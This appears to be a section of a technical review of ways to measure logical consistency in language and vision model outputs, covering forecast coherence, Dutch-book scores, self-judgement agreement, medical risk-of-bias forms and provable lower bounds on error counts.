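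### Allowing for noise

No real forecaster is perfectly consistent. An election model might give a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next, and few people would discard the model for that. Paleka and colleagues therefore count a set of forecasts as a failure only if its arbitrage score is at least 0.01, which is roughly the score for giving the same event probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6.

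They also derived a second score, the frequentist metric, from a statistical test. It imagines a forecaster who simulates the future n times and reports how often each event occurs. Such a forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, and the metric compares the observed inconsistency with that chance variation. For an event and its opposite, the formula is:

frequentist score = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

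The 0.001 prevents division by zero. The cut-off is 0.129, which corresponds to 400 simulations and a 99% confidence level. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.59 score 0.128 and just pass, while 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.143 and fail. The researchers chose 400 simulations to make the two metrics agree on simple cases like these. They didn't estimate how noisy any model was, so a failure doesn't prove that a model's inconsistency exceeds its random variation.

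### Do consistent forecasters make better forecasts?

The base questions had known answers by the time of the study, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. They left out forecasters with a Brier score worse than 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5. Very weak forecasters are likely to be both inaccurate and inconsistent, so including them would have made the correlations look stronger.

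The table gives the results for the arbitrage score. The failure rates are for o1-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. A positive correlation means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Failures, site questions | Failures, news questions | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
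| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks | – | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The failure rates don't show which rules o1-mini understood best. Consequence only requires one number to be no larger than another, so a forecaster who picked both at random would pass about half the time. Negation requires two numbers to add up to almost exactly 1, which rarely happens by luck.

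The paper's introduction reports correlations above 0.9 for some checks, but only one of the 40 individual correlations is that high, the one for the conditional check on site questions with the arbitrage score. Five are negative, all on news questions. At most 14 forecasters remained after the exclusions, so a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and many of the 40 don't.

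The two conditional checks nevertheless did well on both question sets and under both metrics, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.92. They may be more informative because they are harder to pass without thinking about how events are connected. For instance, always answering 0.5 satisfies negation but not the conditional rule. Under the frequentist metric, combining all ten checks also worked fairly well, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

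Some of this association may reflect general ability, since better models tend to do better at both tasks. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the models' error rates on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with their Brier scores, and got 0.55 on site questions and 0.38 on news questions. The conditional checks tracked Brier scores more closely than MMLU did, while the negation check tracked them much less closely on news questions. Because these correlations compare existing models, they don't show that making a model more consistent will improve its forecasts. When the researchers tried to do this, accuracy didn't reliably improve.

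They also released 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028. Evaluators can score consistency on these now, but they can't calculate Brier scores until the outcomes are known.

### Asking about every outcome at once

Newer models look far more consistent in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. By October 2025, the benchmark covered 1,367 resolved events with 72,136 possible outcomes. About three-quarters of the events were in sports.

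The benchmark includes two consistency tests. If exactly one of several outcomes can happen, such as one team winning a championship, a model passes if its probabilities add up to 1 within a small tolerance. If outcomes form a chain, their probabilities must follow the right order. For example, Bitcoin can't be more likely to end 2026 above $220,000 than above $200,000. The score for a chain is the share of neighbouring pairs in the right order. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the events that suited each test.

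The 21 models compared scored 0.993 to 0.996 for exclusive outcomes and 0.901 to 0.999 for chains. The researchers conclude that most models handle these simple structures reliably.

Prophet Arena's question format makes consistency much easier, though. Each model receives all the outcomes of an event in one prompt and gives their probabilities together, so it can make them add up. The prompt also includes current market prices, which are already roughly consistent. Paleka and colleagues asked about each event separately and gave no prices.

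The scores are also a poor guide to accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score for exclusive outcomes (0.996) but the worst Brier score of any model (0.303). Grok-3-Mini had the lowest chain score (0.901), but its Brier score of 0.189 was close to the best, GPT-5's 0.184. Nearly every model passes these tests, so the small differences between their scores are not a sound basis for ranking them.

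More recent evidence suggests that asking related questions separately still exposes contradictions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1 with web search as a forecaster and tested it on 1,587 questions from mid-2026. For each question, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the opposite question, a set of alternatives of which exactly one had to happen, and a chain of increasingly general events. The forecaster answered each one separately.

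Its squared error on opposites averaged 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points between the sum of the two probabilities and 1. For sets of three or more alternatives, the squared error was 0.224, or a typical gap of about 47 points. Both gaps are much larger than the roughly 10 points that Paleka and colleagues allowed for an even-odds event and its opposite. The questions and models differ from Prophet Arena's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking for each probability separately.

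### Scoring a whole set of forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested that effect directly in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti shows that a bettor can make one against a set of probabilities exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. Paleka and colleagues tested chosen relations one at a time, but Andrews and Sarkar looked for the best bet against a whole set of forecasts, which covers every relation among the events.

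Each prompt gave a model a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The four basic ranges had boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. There are 14 events if we count every combination of these ranges except none and all four.

Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i and bᵢ the amount that the bettor stakes on it, with a negative amount for a bet against it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens when the return falls in range j, and 0 otherwise. The score is:

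max over b of [minⱼ Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], where Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

The sum is the bettor's profit if the return falls in range j. The minimum is the profit in the worst range for the bettor, and the maximum is that worst-case profit under the best set of bets. Linear programming finds the exact answer.

In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is less than the third. A bettor who stakes a third of a unit on each narrow range and a third against the wide one is guaranteed a profit of 0.0334 / 3, or about 0.011.

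The score can also be understood, more intuitively, as the smallest change that would make the forecasts coherent, measured by the forecast that changes most. In the example, raising each of the two narrow forecasts by 0.011 and lowering the wide one by the same amount removes the contradiction.

This score isn't on the same scale as Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage score. Forecasts of 0.6 for both an event and its opposite score 0.1 here, compared with 0.04 on theirs. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.05, and so do forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01, so this score lacks the arbitrage score's extra sensitivity near 0 and 1. Adding events can raise the score but never lower it, so comparisons between models are fair only if all the models answer the same questions.

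Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date from August to December 2025. The most coherent model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had an average score of 0.0021, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, had 0.1994. Mistral's score means that at least one of its forecasts typically had to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.1966 to 0.2157.

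The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Coherence also separated the models more clearly. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence but only 32 in Brier score. One reason is that stock returns are hard to predict, so even an excellent forecaster can be only slightly more accurate than the others, while a forecaster can be perfectly coherent however unpredictable the returns are.

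The correlation comes from one kind of question in one domain. Part of it may follow from how the Brier score works, because for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better whatever the outcomes. Some models' training data also extended past the test dates, so those models may have seen the outcomes.

### How the questions change the score

When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B for all 14 probabilities in one prompt, the incoherence fell to about the size of rounding errors. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing events with weaker logical connections made the answers less coherent. This supports the view that Prophet Arena's high scores are due in large part to its format, although the experiment covered only one model.

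Coherence improved when the model was given the number of past returns that fell in each range. It got worse when the model was told to count the returns itself, start from those proportions and then apply its judgement. Adding the company's name or a news headline also made it worse.

The researchers also added irrelevant notes, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", and most of them significantly increased incoherence. The largest increases, up to about tenfold, came from a note expressing optimism and from one giving the user's "gut" estimate of 70%. If a hint like that pulls the forecasts for an event and its opposite towards 0.7, their sum will rise above 1.

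Randomness contributed only slightly to the incoherence. The model gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of questions, and averaging the attempts reduced incoherence only modestly.

Questions that connected several events were harder. In one experiment, the researchers asked about two stocks separately and then about combinations, such as both falling sharply on the same day. Including the combinations raised the score by 0.0024, more than the model's average score on the basic test. Because a larger set of questions gives a bettor more opportunities, the researchers also compared sets of equal size. The sets with tighter logical connections still scored higher, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

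These effects complicate comparisons between models. Andrews and Sarkar haven't shown that the 15 models would rank in the same order under a different prompt, so a coherence score describes a model under a particular prompt. An evaluator who wants to know how a forecaster will behave in use should ask questions the way its users will, usually one at a time, and report the exact prompt with the score.

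The researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. Its average scores were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, each more than three times its score for the next day. Nobody can calculate the matching Brier scores for years.

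## Checking the answers of language and vision models

The laws of probability connect forecasts, so an evaluator can check them against each other with arithmetic. An answer in words usually has no related answer to check it against, so the evaluator has to ask a second question whose answer depends on the first. The evaluator can ask the same question in another format, ask about related facts, have the model judge its own output, or compare an overall verdict with the detailed answers that should lead to it. Four studies from 2026 each tried one of these methods. In all four, some of the contradictions may come from how the researchers asked the questions rather than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

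### The same question in two formats

In a multiple-choice question, one of the choices is right, so a model can answer by picking the least bad one. It can't do this when each choice is a separate yes/no question. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (Gu, Leong and colleagues, 2026) compares the two formats for models that answer questions about images. Its vision-language logical consistency metric needs no gold labels, but it does need the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers.

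Let Mₖ be the probability of choice k in the multiple-choice question, and let Yₖ be the probability of "yes" when the model is asked about choice k alone. The yes/no answers combine into one number for each choice:

Jₖ = √(Yₖ × minᵢ≠ₖ(1 − Yᵢ))

This is high only if the model accepts choice k and rejects all the others. The minimum picks out the rival that the model is most inclined to accept. The score for the question is then:

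score = maxₖ √(Mₖ × Jₖ)

Suppose a photograph shows a heron and the model gives these probabilities:

| | Heron | Stork | Duck | Gull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (M) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| "Yes" when asked alone (Y) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For the heron, J is √(0.95 × 0.40), or 0.616, and the score is √(0.90 × 0.616), or 0.745. The other three choices give less than 0.1, so 0.745 is the score for the question. If the model had given the stork only 0.05, the score would have been 0.91.

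A score of 0.745 is high for a model that accepts two different birds in one picture, because the square roots raise all the scores. A model that knew nothing, and so gave each choice 0.25 and answered every yes/no question with 0.5, would still score 0.35. A model that confidently accepts every choice scores lower.

Gu and colleagues tested 11 open models on several benchmarks. NegBench, which tests whether models understand negation, uses two older image collections, COCO and VOC2007. ConBench and MMMU demand more reasoning and knowledge. The researchers compared the average score of each model with its plain accuracy and with an F1 score:

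| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| NegBench, COCO | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| NegBench, VOC2007 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| ConBench | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| MMMU | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| NaturalBench | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| NatConBench | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The F1 column looks better than it is because the metric and F1 agree partly by construction. F1 here combines a model's multiple-choice accuracy with its "joint accuracy", the share of questions on which J for the right choice is above 0.5, instead of the usual precision and recall. The metric combines M and J from the same answers to the same questions, but doesn't use the gold labels that F1 adds.

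Plain accuracy is a more independent comparison, although on NegBench, ConBench and MMMU it also shares the multiple-choice half of the test. With 11 models, a correlation must reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the correlations for ConBench and MMMU are lower than that. The NegBench correlations also depend heavily on one weak model, Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, which answered only about 24% of the questions correctly on each image set. Without it, they fall from 0.83 to 0.73 and from 0.92 to 0.77. On ConBench, Gemma 3.0 had the highest score but ranked seventh for accuracy.

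Each item in NaturalBench has two similar images and two questions, and each question has opposite answers for the two images. The metric compares a model's yes/no answers with its choices when asked to match a question to an image. An evaluator needs to know only that the answers alternate, not which pairing is right. For a new task with no such pairs, Gu and colleagues suggest combining image–question pairs at random, assuming that a question about one image is unlikely to be true of another. NatConBench is their set of questions in this format.

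The same models scored very differently in the two formats. InternVL-3.0 chose the right answer to 93.2% of the COCO questions, but its joint accuracy was 54.1%, even though the standard for joint accuracy was lenient enough that the heron example would pass. On MMMU, its accuracy was 55.4% and its joint accuracy was 12.5%.

The question format probably explains some of this gap. A multiple-choice question asks for the best answer, while a yes/no question asks whether an answer is right, and both "a dog" and "a dog on a sofa" can be right about the same picture. A model can also answer a hard multiple-choice question by ruling out three wrong answers, without being able to confirm the fourth. And some models may simply answer yes too readily. On COCO, models with higher scores tended to accept more than one choice less often. An evaluator could reword the yes/no question as "Is this the best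 of the four descriptions?" and see how many contradictions remain.

Gu and colleagues also used the metric to select answers, keeping only those with M and J both above 0.5. When a model's average score on a benchmark was above 0.3, usually more than 80% of the selected answers were right. That would be a large improvement on MMMU, where no model answered more than 58% of the questions correctly, but only two of the 11 models averaged above 0.3 there. The gain isn't large on COCO, where InternVL-3.0 was right 93% of the time without selection.

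### Neighbouring facts

A model can give the right answer every time and still contradict it when asked a related question. One model in Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), *Illusions of Confidence?*, always answered that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad started in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine. But when the researchers asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. They then showed it a text claiming that "verified records" place Burnham Junction in that county, and it changed its answer from Belfast to Burnham Junction.

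Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether failures on neighbouring facts predict this kind of collapse. Let p₀ be the share of a model's answers to the main question that are right, and p₁ to pₘ the same share for each of m neighbouring questions. Their score, Neighbor-Consistency Belief, is:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

If a model always gets the main question right and gets four neighbours right 100%, 90%, 80% and 10% of the time, the score is 0.52. The ordinary average of the four would be 0.70. If the model always gets even one neighbour wrong, the score is 0.

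The formula needs gold labels for the main question and every neighbour, so it measures accuracy across a cluster of facts rather than logical consistency. An evaluator could, however, find a contradiction like the one about Belfast without any labels.

The dataset has 2,000 facts that don't change over time, with about eight neighbours each. A language model wrote the neighbouring questions, and the researchers kept a question only if at least two of three human experts approved it. For each model, they took the facts it had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, ranked them by the score, and compared the bottom and top 35%. The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percent, after the model saw one misleading statement, either from another AI system or from a source such as a blog or a journal:

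| Model | AI peer, low score | AI peer, high score | Source, low score | Source, high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

All four models were right 30 times out of 30 on both groups of facts, so repeating the question could not have revealed this difference. But its size depends on the prompt. When OLMo 2 had to reason step by step before answering, misleading sources lowered its accuracy by 22.6% on the low-scoring facts and 21.9% on the high-scoring ones.

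The score may partly measure how well known a fact is. When a language model rated the facts' popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. It also rated the low-scoring facts as more difficult. Famous facts probably appear many times in a model's training data, which could explain both its success on the neighbours and its resistance to misleading text. Comparing facts of equal popularity would help show whether the score measures more than popularity.

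Wording can also produce a false contradiction. One model answered that King Kamehameha IV founded the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii with Queen Emma, then answered no to "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" Without "Queen", the question could refer to any Emma. The questions also differed in format, since the main questions were open-ended and the neighbouring ones were yes/no or multiple-choice.

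A changed answer doesn't prove that the knowledge was weak either. The prompts showed the model other participants' answers first, and a model trained to use the text in its prompt may adopt those answers. When the researchers asked Qwen3 to reconsider, the fall in correct answers on its low-scoring facts shrank from 28.8% to 16.0%, so the model could still produce many of the correct answers it had abandoned.

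### The model as judge of its own output

Many AI systems have a model write something and then review it. The review means little if the model judges by a different standard than it writes by. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tests for this mismatch across 12 tasks, 10 models and 491 concepts, such as "Bayes' rule" and "myocardial infarction".

In one task, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then solves the new question. In another, it answers a question correctly but gives a deliberately wrong explanation, then judges whether the explanation is wrong. In others, it gives an example of a concept, or an example with a list of its attributes, and later judges whether the example is valid or all the attributes hold.

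Chance agreement differs between tasks, so the researchers correct for it:

corrected agreement = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Corrected for chance, agreement of 80% becomes 0.6 on a yes/no task, where chance is 50%, and 0.75 on a task with five choices, where chance is 20%. Averaged over the models, corrected agreement was 0.89 for valid examples but 0.40 for "none of the above". It was −0.08, about chance, when the model had to give a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then recognise the reasoning as incomplete. Randomness explains little of the disagreement. The researchers ran 200 cases five times each, and on average 92% of the runs gave the case's most common result.

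A disagreement doesn't show whether the model failed at writing its answer or at judging it. On the task that asked for a deliberately wrong explanation, GPT-4o had perfect agreement and GPT-5 had −0.05. GPT-5 may have judged its explanations poorly, or it may have failed to write wrong ones and then correctly judged them to be sound. Vague wording makes the cause even harder to identify. Gemini 2.5 described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then said that not all of these attributes held. "Frequently observed" is debatable, and one debatable attribute is enough to fail the whole list.

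Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared agreement with how often models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. They calculated this rate for each of 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, and controlled for the model's accuracy on medical exam questions. Models with higher agreement repeated more of the mistakes. The coefficient was 1.116 on the log-odds scale, so an increase of 0.2 in corrected agreement goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036).

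This result rests on differences between just ten models, and the link weakened substantially when the researchers left out the task about incomplete reasoning. Within a single model, agreement on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (coefficient 0.147, p = 0.66), so an evaluator can't use agreement to find the topics on which a model is unsafe.

A tendency to agree could explain the link. In ten of the 12 tasks, the consistent answer is always "yes", such as when the model is asked to confirm that an example is valid or that an explanation is wrong. A model that answered yes to everything would get a perfect score on all ten, even after correcting for chance, and might also approve bad medical advice. A stricter model that found real faults in its own output would lose points. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistency.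 Half of the questions could ask for the opposite judgement, so that "no" would be the consistent answer.

The score also depends on which cases count. For multiple-choice benchmarks, the researchers excluded questions that a model had originally answered wrongly. This step requires gold labels. They also excluded refusals, such as GPT-5.2's refusal to write a deliberately wrong explanation about exercise. The ten models' scores therefore come from somewhat different sets of questions.

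### Verdicts that should follow from the details

Some professions use written rules to turn detailed findings into a verdict. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, publishes a tool called RoB 2 for judging whether a clinical trial's design could have distorted its results. Reviewers answer 22 questions in five areas, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Rules turn the answers in each area into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk", and the five ratings lead to an overall one.

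Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, had ten language models fill in this form 626 times, for results from 201 trials. They checked three things: whether a model answered "not applicable" exactly when an earlier answer made a question irrelevant, whether its rating of each area followed from its own detailed answers, and whether its overall rating equalled the worst of its five area ratings. None of these checks needs a gold label. The last column of the table gives the share of forms with no violation of any kind:

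| Model | "Not applicable" used correctly | Area rating follows | Overall rating follows | Whole form consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the low figures in the last column to errors that compound over many steps. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, most of the shortfall comes from one area, departures from the planned treatment, where its rating followed from its answers only 58.5% of the time. Multiplying its rates for all five areas gives 47%, almost exactly the share of forms on which all five ratings followed from the answers (46.8%). Without that one area, the product would be 81%.

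The overall ratings were near-perfect partly because the prompt for them listed the five area ratings, so the model only had to pick the worst. Format may also explain some of the failures with "not applicable". In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered a question about missing data that it should have skipped under the form's instructions. It filled in the form incorrectly, but the extra answer doesn't contradict anything else it wrote about the trial. The researchers retried or excluded replies that their software couldn't read, but this removes only broken formatting, not errors of this kind.

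The rules themselves may be too strict if they leave out known exceptions. Huang and colleagues counted it as a violation when Gemini 3.1 Pro rated four areas of a trial "some concerns" and the trial as a whole "high risk". But they also say in their description of RoB 2 that concerns in several areas can raise the overall risk rating, so the model may have applied the tool correctly.

A similar doubt applies to the area with the worst results. In one example, the model answered that patients and carers knew which treatment each patient received, that the trial had caused no departures from the planned treatment, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the risk as low, while the benchmark's rule gives "some concerns". If Cochrane's guidance allows a low rating for those answers, the benchmark is wrong, and correcting it could substantially raise the figures for whole forms.

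The benchmark also has experts' ratings, so the researchers could look for correct ratings that a model's own answers don't support. They report 635 of these among 2,769 area ratings by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 170 cases of the reverse, in which the model's rating was wrong but its answers implied the right one. These counts contradict the consistency rates. In both kinds of case the model's rating differs from the one its answers imply, so the total of 805 can't exceed the number of ratings that differed in this way, which was 12.4%, or about 343. Unsupported correct ratings probably do occur, but if the consistency rates are right, the true number for this model must be well below 635.

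A second part of the benchmark tests whether models can cite the evidence for a rating. It uses 1,048 items based on an older version of Cochrane's tool, for which experts had marked the sentences that justified their ratings. The researchers measured the overlap between the model's sentences and the experts' by intersection over union. They called a correct rating with an overlap below 0.8 a "blind guess". Blind guesses made up between 32% and 48% of all answers, depending on the model.

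The term "blind guess" is too harsh for many of these answers. If the experts cited one sentence and the model cited that sentence and one more, the overlap is 0.5 and the answer counts as a blind guess. In one example about missing data, the experts marked a sentence on how many patients the trial planned to recruit. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited two other sentences. One explained how the trial filled in missing data, which seems at least as relevant. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses was 46.5% with an overlap cut-off of 0.9 but 3.1% with a cut-off of 0.1, so most of the answers counted as blind guesses at the higher cut-off cited at least some of the experts' evidence.

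## What a failed check proves and what a passed check does not

Some contradictions in language models' answers may come from faulty questions or faulty rules. When a rule has no exceptions and the facts behind it are right, a violation proves that at least one answer is wrong. Fluri and colleagues therefore worked mainly with hard rules, accepting that they would miss some mistakes so they could be sure every violation was real. A passed check proves much less, because wrong answers can agree with each other.

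### The smallest possible number of errors

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 200 yes/no questions and, separately, the opposite of each one. On 30 pairs, the model gives the same answer to both. Each of these pairs contains an error, and no two pairs share an answer, so the model made at least 30 errors in 400 answers, an error rate of at least 7.5%.

Because these are yes/no questions, each contradictory pair contains exactly one error. In the other 170 pairs, the answers are either both right or both wrong, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. The total number of errors could therefore be anywhere from 30 to 370, an error rate of 7.5% to 92.5%.

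These limits apply only to the 400 answers. If the pairs are a random sample from a larger set, the 15% violation rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the safe minimum error rate for the whole set is closer to 5%. The minimum also falls if some violations are false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni found that only about 60% of the violations they checked by hand were real. At that rate, 30 violations would mean at least 18 errors, or 4.5% of the answers.

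### Rules that overlap

An evaluator can't assume that violations involving the same answer are separate errors. In the earlier family example, a model predicted that Tom was Ann's brother when he was her uncle, and this broke one rule five times. Correcting that prediction removes all five violations, so they prove only one error.

In general, the minimum number of errors is the size of the smallest set of answers you could change to remove every violation without creating new ones. Correcting all the real errors would do this, so there can't be fewer real errors than that.

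Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases*, use the same idea to measure how inconsistent a database is. In one of their examples, they took five correct airport records and changed four values, which have asterisks here:

| Record | Town | Country | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leoti | US | North America |
| 2 | Key West | USA* | America* |
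| 3 | Key West | US | North America |
| 4 | Key West | USA* | North America |
| 5 | Key West | US | America* |

Under the rules, a town has one country and one continent, and a country has one continent. "US" and "USA" count as different countries. The four Key West records all clash with one another, and record 5 also clashes with record 1, which makes seven clashes. At most one Key West record can be right, so at least three records are wrong, and the true number is three. But the rules don't identify which three, because an evaluator could remove all the clashes by keeping record 1 with record 2, 3 or 4.

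Counting broken rules can also underestimate the number of wrong answers. Suppose the rules are that cats and dogs are mammals and that mammals are vertebrates, and the evaluator knows that an animal is either a cat or a dog. A model says that it is a cat, not a dog, not a mammal and not a vertebrate. These answers break only the rule that cats are mammals, since the rule about vertebrates applies only when the model says the animal is a mammal. But at least two answers are wrong, because cats and dogs are both mammals and vertebrates.

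*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows that finding the smallest set is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. *Repair-Based Degrees of Database Inconsistency* (2018) reports that when every clash involves just two records, the time needed to find it grows steeply with the number of records to remove but only in proportion to the size of the database.

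Livshits and colleagues also propose a faster approximation that lets a record count as partly wrong, as long as the fractions for any two clashing records add up to at least 1. For the airport records the smallest total is 2.5, and since the number of wrong records must be whole, this still proves that at least three are wrong. An even simpler method counts clashes that have no record in common, but here it proves only that at least two records are wrong.

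Some contradictions appear only when three or more answers are considered together. "Ann is older than Ben", "Ben is older than Cal" and "Cal is older than Ann" are compatible two at a time but not all together. He et al. show that such chains can be any length, with every claim needed for the contradiction. A contradiction proves only that at least one claim is wrong, which is half of the claims in a pair but 5% of the claims in a set of 20. He et al. also use a language model to decide whether a set of claims is consistent. The model can be mistaken, so the violations it reports don't strictly prove that any claim is wrong.

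### Which accuracies a disagreement rules out

The same reasoning works when several models or people answer the same questions. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) asks which levels of accuracy remain possible given their answers but no answer key.

A single set of answers rules out very little. Suppose a classifier labels ten items "a" or "b". There are 286 possible combinations of how many items really are "a", how many of those it gets right and how many of the "b" items it gets right. If we learn that it labelled four items "a" and six "b", only 35 combinations remain, but they still include both 0% and 100% accuracy.

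A second set of answers can reveal errors if it differs from the first. When two experts disagree on 20% of items, at least one is wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy is at most 90%. Human experts disagree on about 20% of items in MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges decide which of two chatbot answers is better. Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should report the experts' maximum possible accuracy. If two experts agree on every item, their accuracies must be equal but could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

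In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel turns this into an alarm for language models that grade other models. The example has 25 comparisons from MT-Bench and two graders, GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators. (The two papers differ on which row belongs to which grader.)

| | Answer A better | Answer B better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
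| Grader 2 | 4 | 18 | 3 |

The paper's summary counts show nine disagreements, so the graders made at least nine errors in 50 grades. They made 21 errors, more than twice the provable minimum, when judged by the majority votes of human experts.

The alarm tests whether both graders could meet a chosen standard. Suppose that each grader must get at least a share t of the true A's right, and the same share of the true B's and of the true ties. Let n_A, n_B and n_T be the unknown true numbers, which add up to 25. Grader 2 gave only four A's and so can't have got more than four right, which means that t × n_A ≤ 4. In the same way, t × n_B ≤ 10 because of grader 1, and t × n_T ≤ 3 because of grader 2. Adding the three gives:

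25t ≤ 17, so t ≤ 0.68

Since the true numbers are whole, the highest share that both graders could reach is two-thirds. If the standard is any higher, at least one grader fails it on at least one label, whatever the right answers are.

Corrada-Emmanuel gives lower limits of 46% in one paper and 50% in the other, but neither can be right. If the answer key had 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties, both graders could get at least two-thirds of each label right and still match all the agreements and disagreements in the summary counts.

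The alarm proves only that no answer key would let both graders meet the standard. It can't identify which grader is at fault, or distinguish bad graders from questions that have no right answer. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) makes the general point that an evaluator can establish consistency from the answers alone, but needs the answer key to establish whether an evaluation is true.

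### Every incoherent forecast has a better replacement

A contradiction between probabilities proves that the forecaster could have done better. It doesn't prove that one of them is false, because a forecast of 0.6 is neither right nor wrong by itself. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, show that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set gets a better score whatever happens, and that no set is certain to score better than a coherent one.

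The theorem holds for any continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes an event has a 0.6 chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 for announcing 0.65. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome isn't proper, because announcing 0.65 would lower that person's expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47.

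The proof is short for squared error and a single event. Let a be the forecast for the event and b the forecast for its opposite, and let s = a + b − 1 be the amount by which their sum misses 1. Subtracting s/2 from each forecast makes them coherent. If the event happens, the total squared error falls by:

(1 − a)² + b² − (1 − a + s/2)² − (b − s/2)² = s(a + b − 1) − s²/2 = s²/2

If the opposite happens, a and b swap and the result is the same. For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6, s is 0.2, so changing both to 0.5 lowers the total squared error by 0.02, from 0.52 to 0.50, either way.

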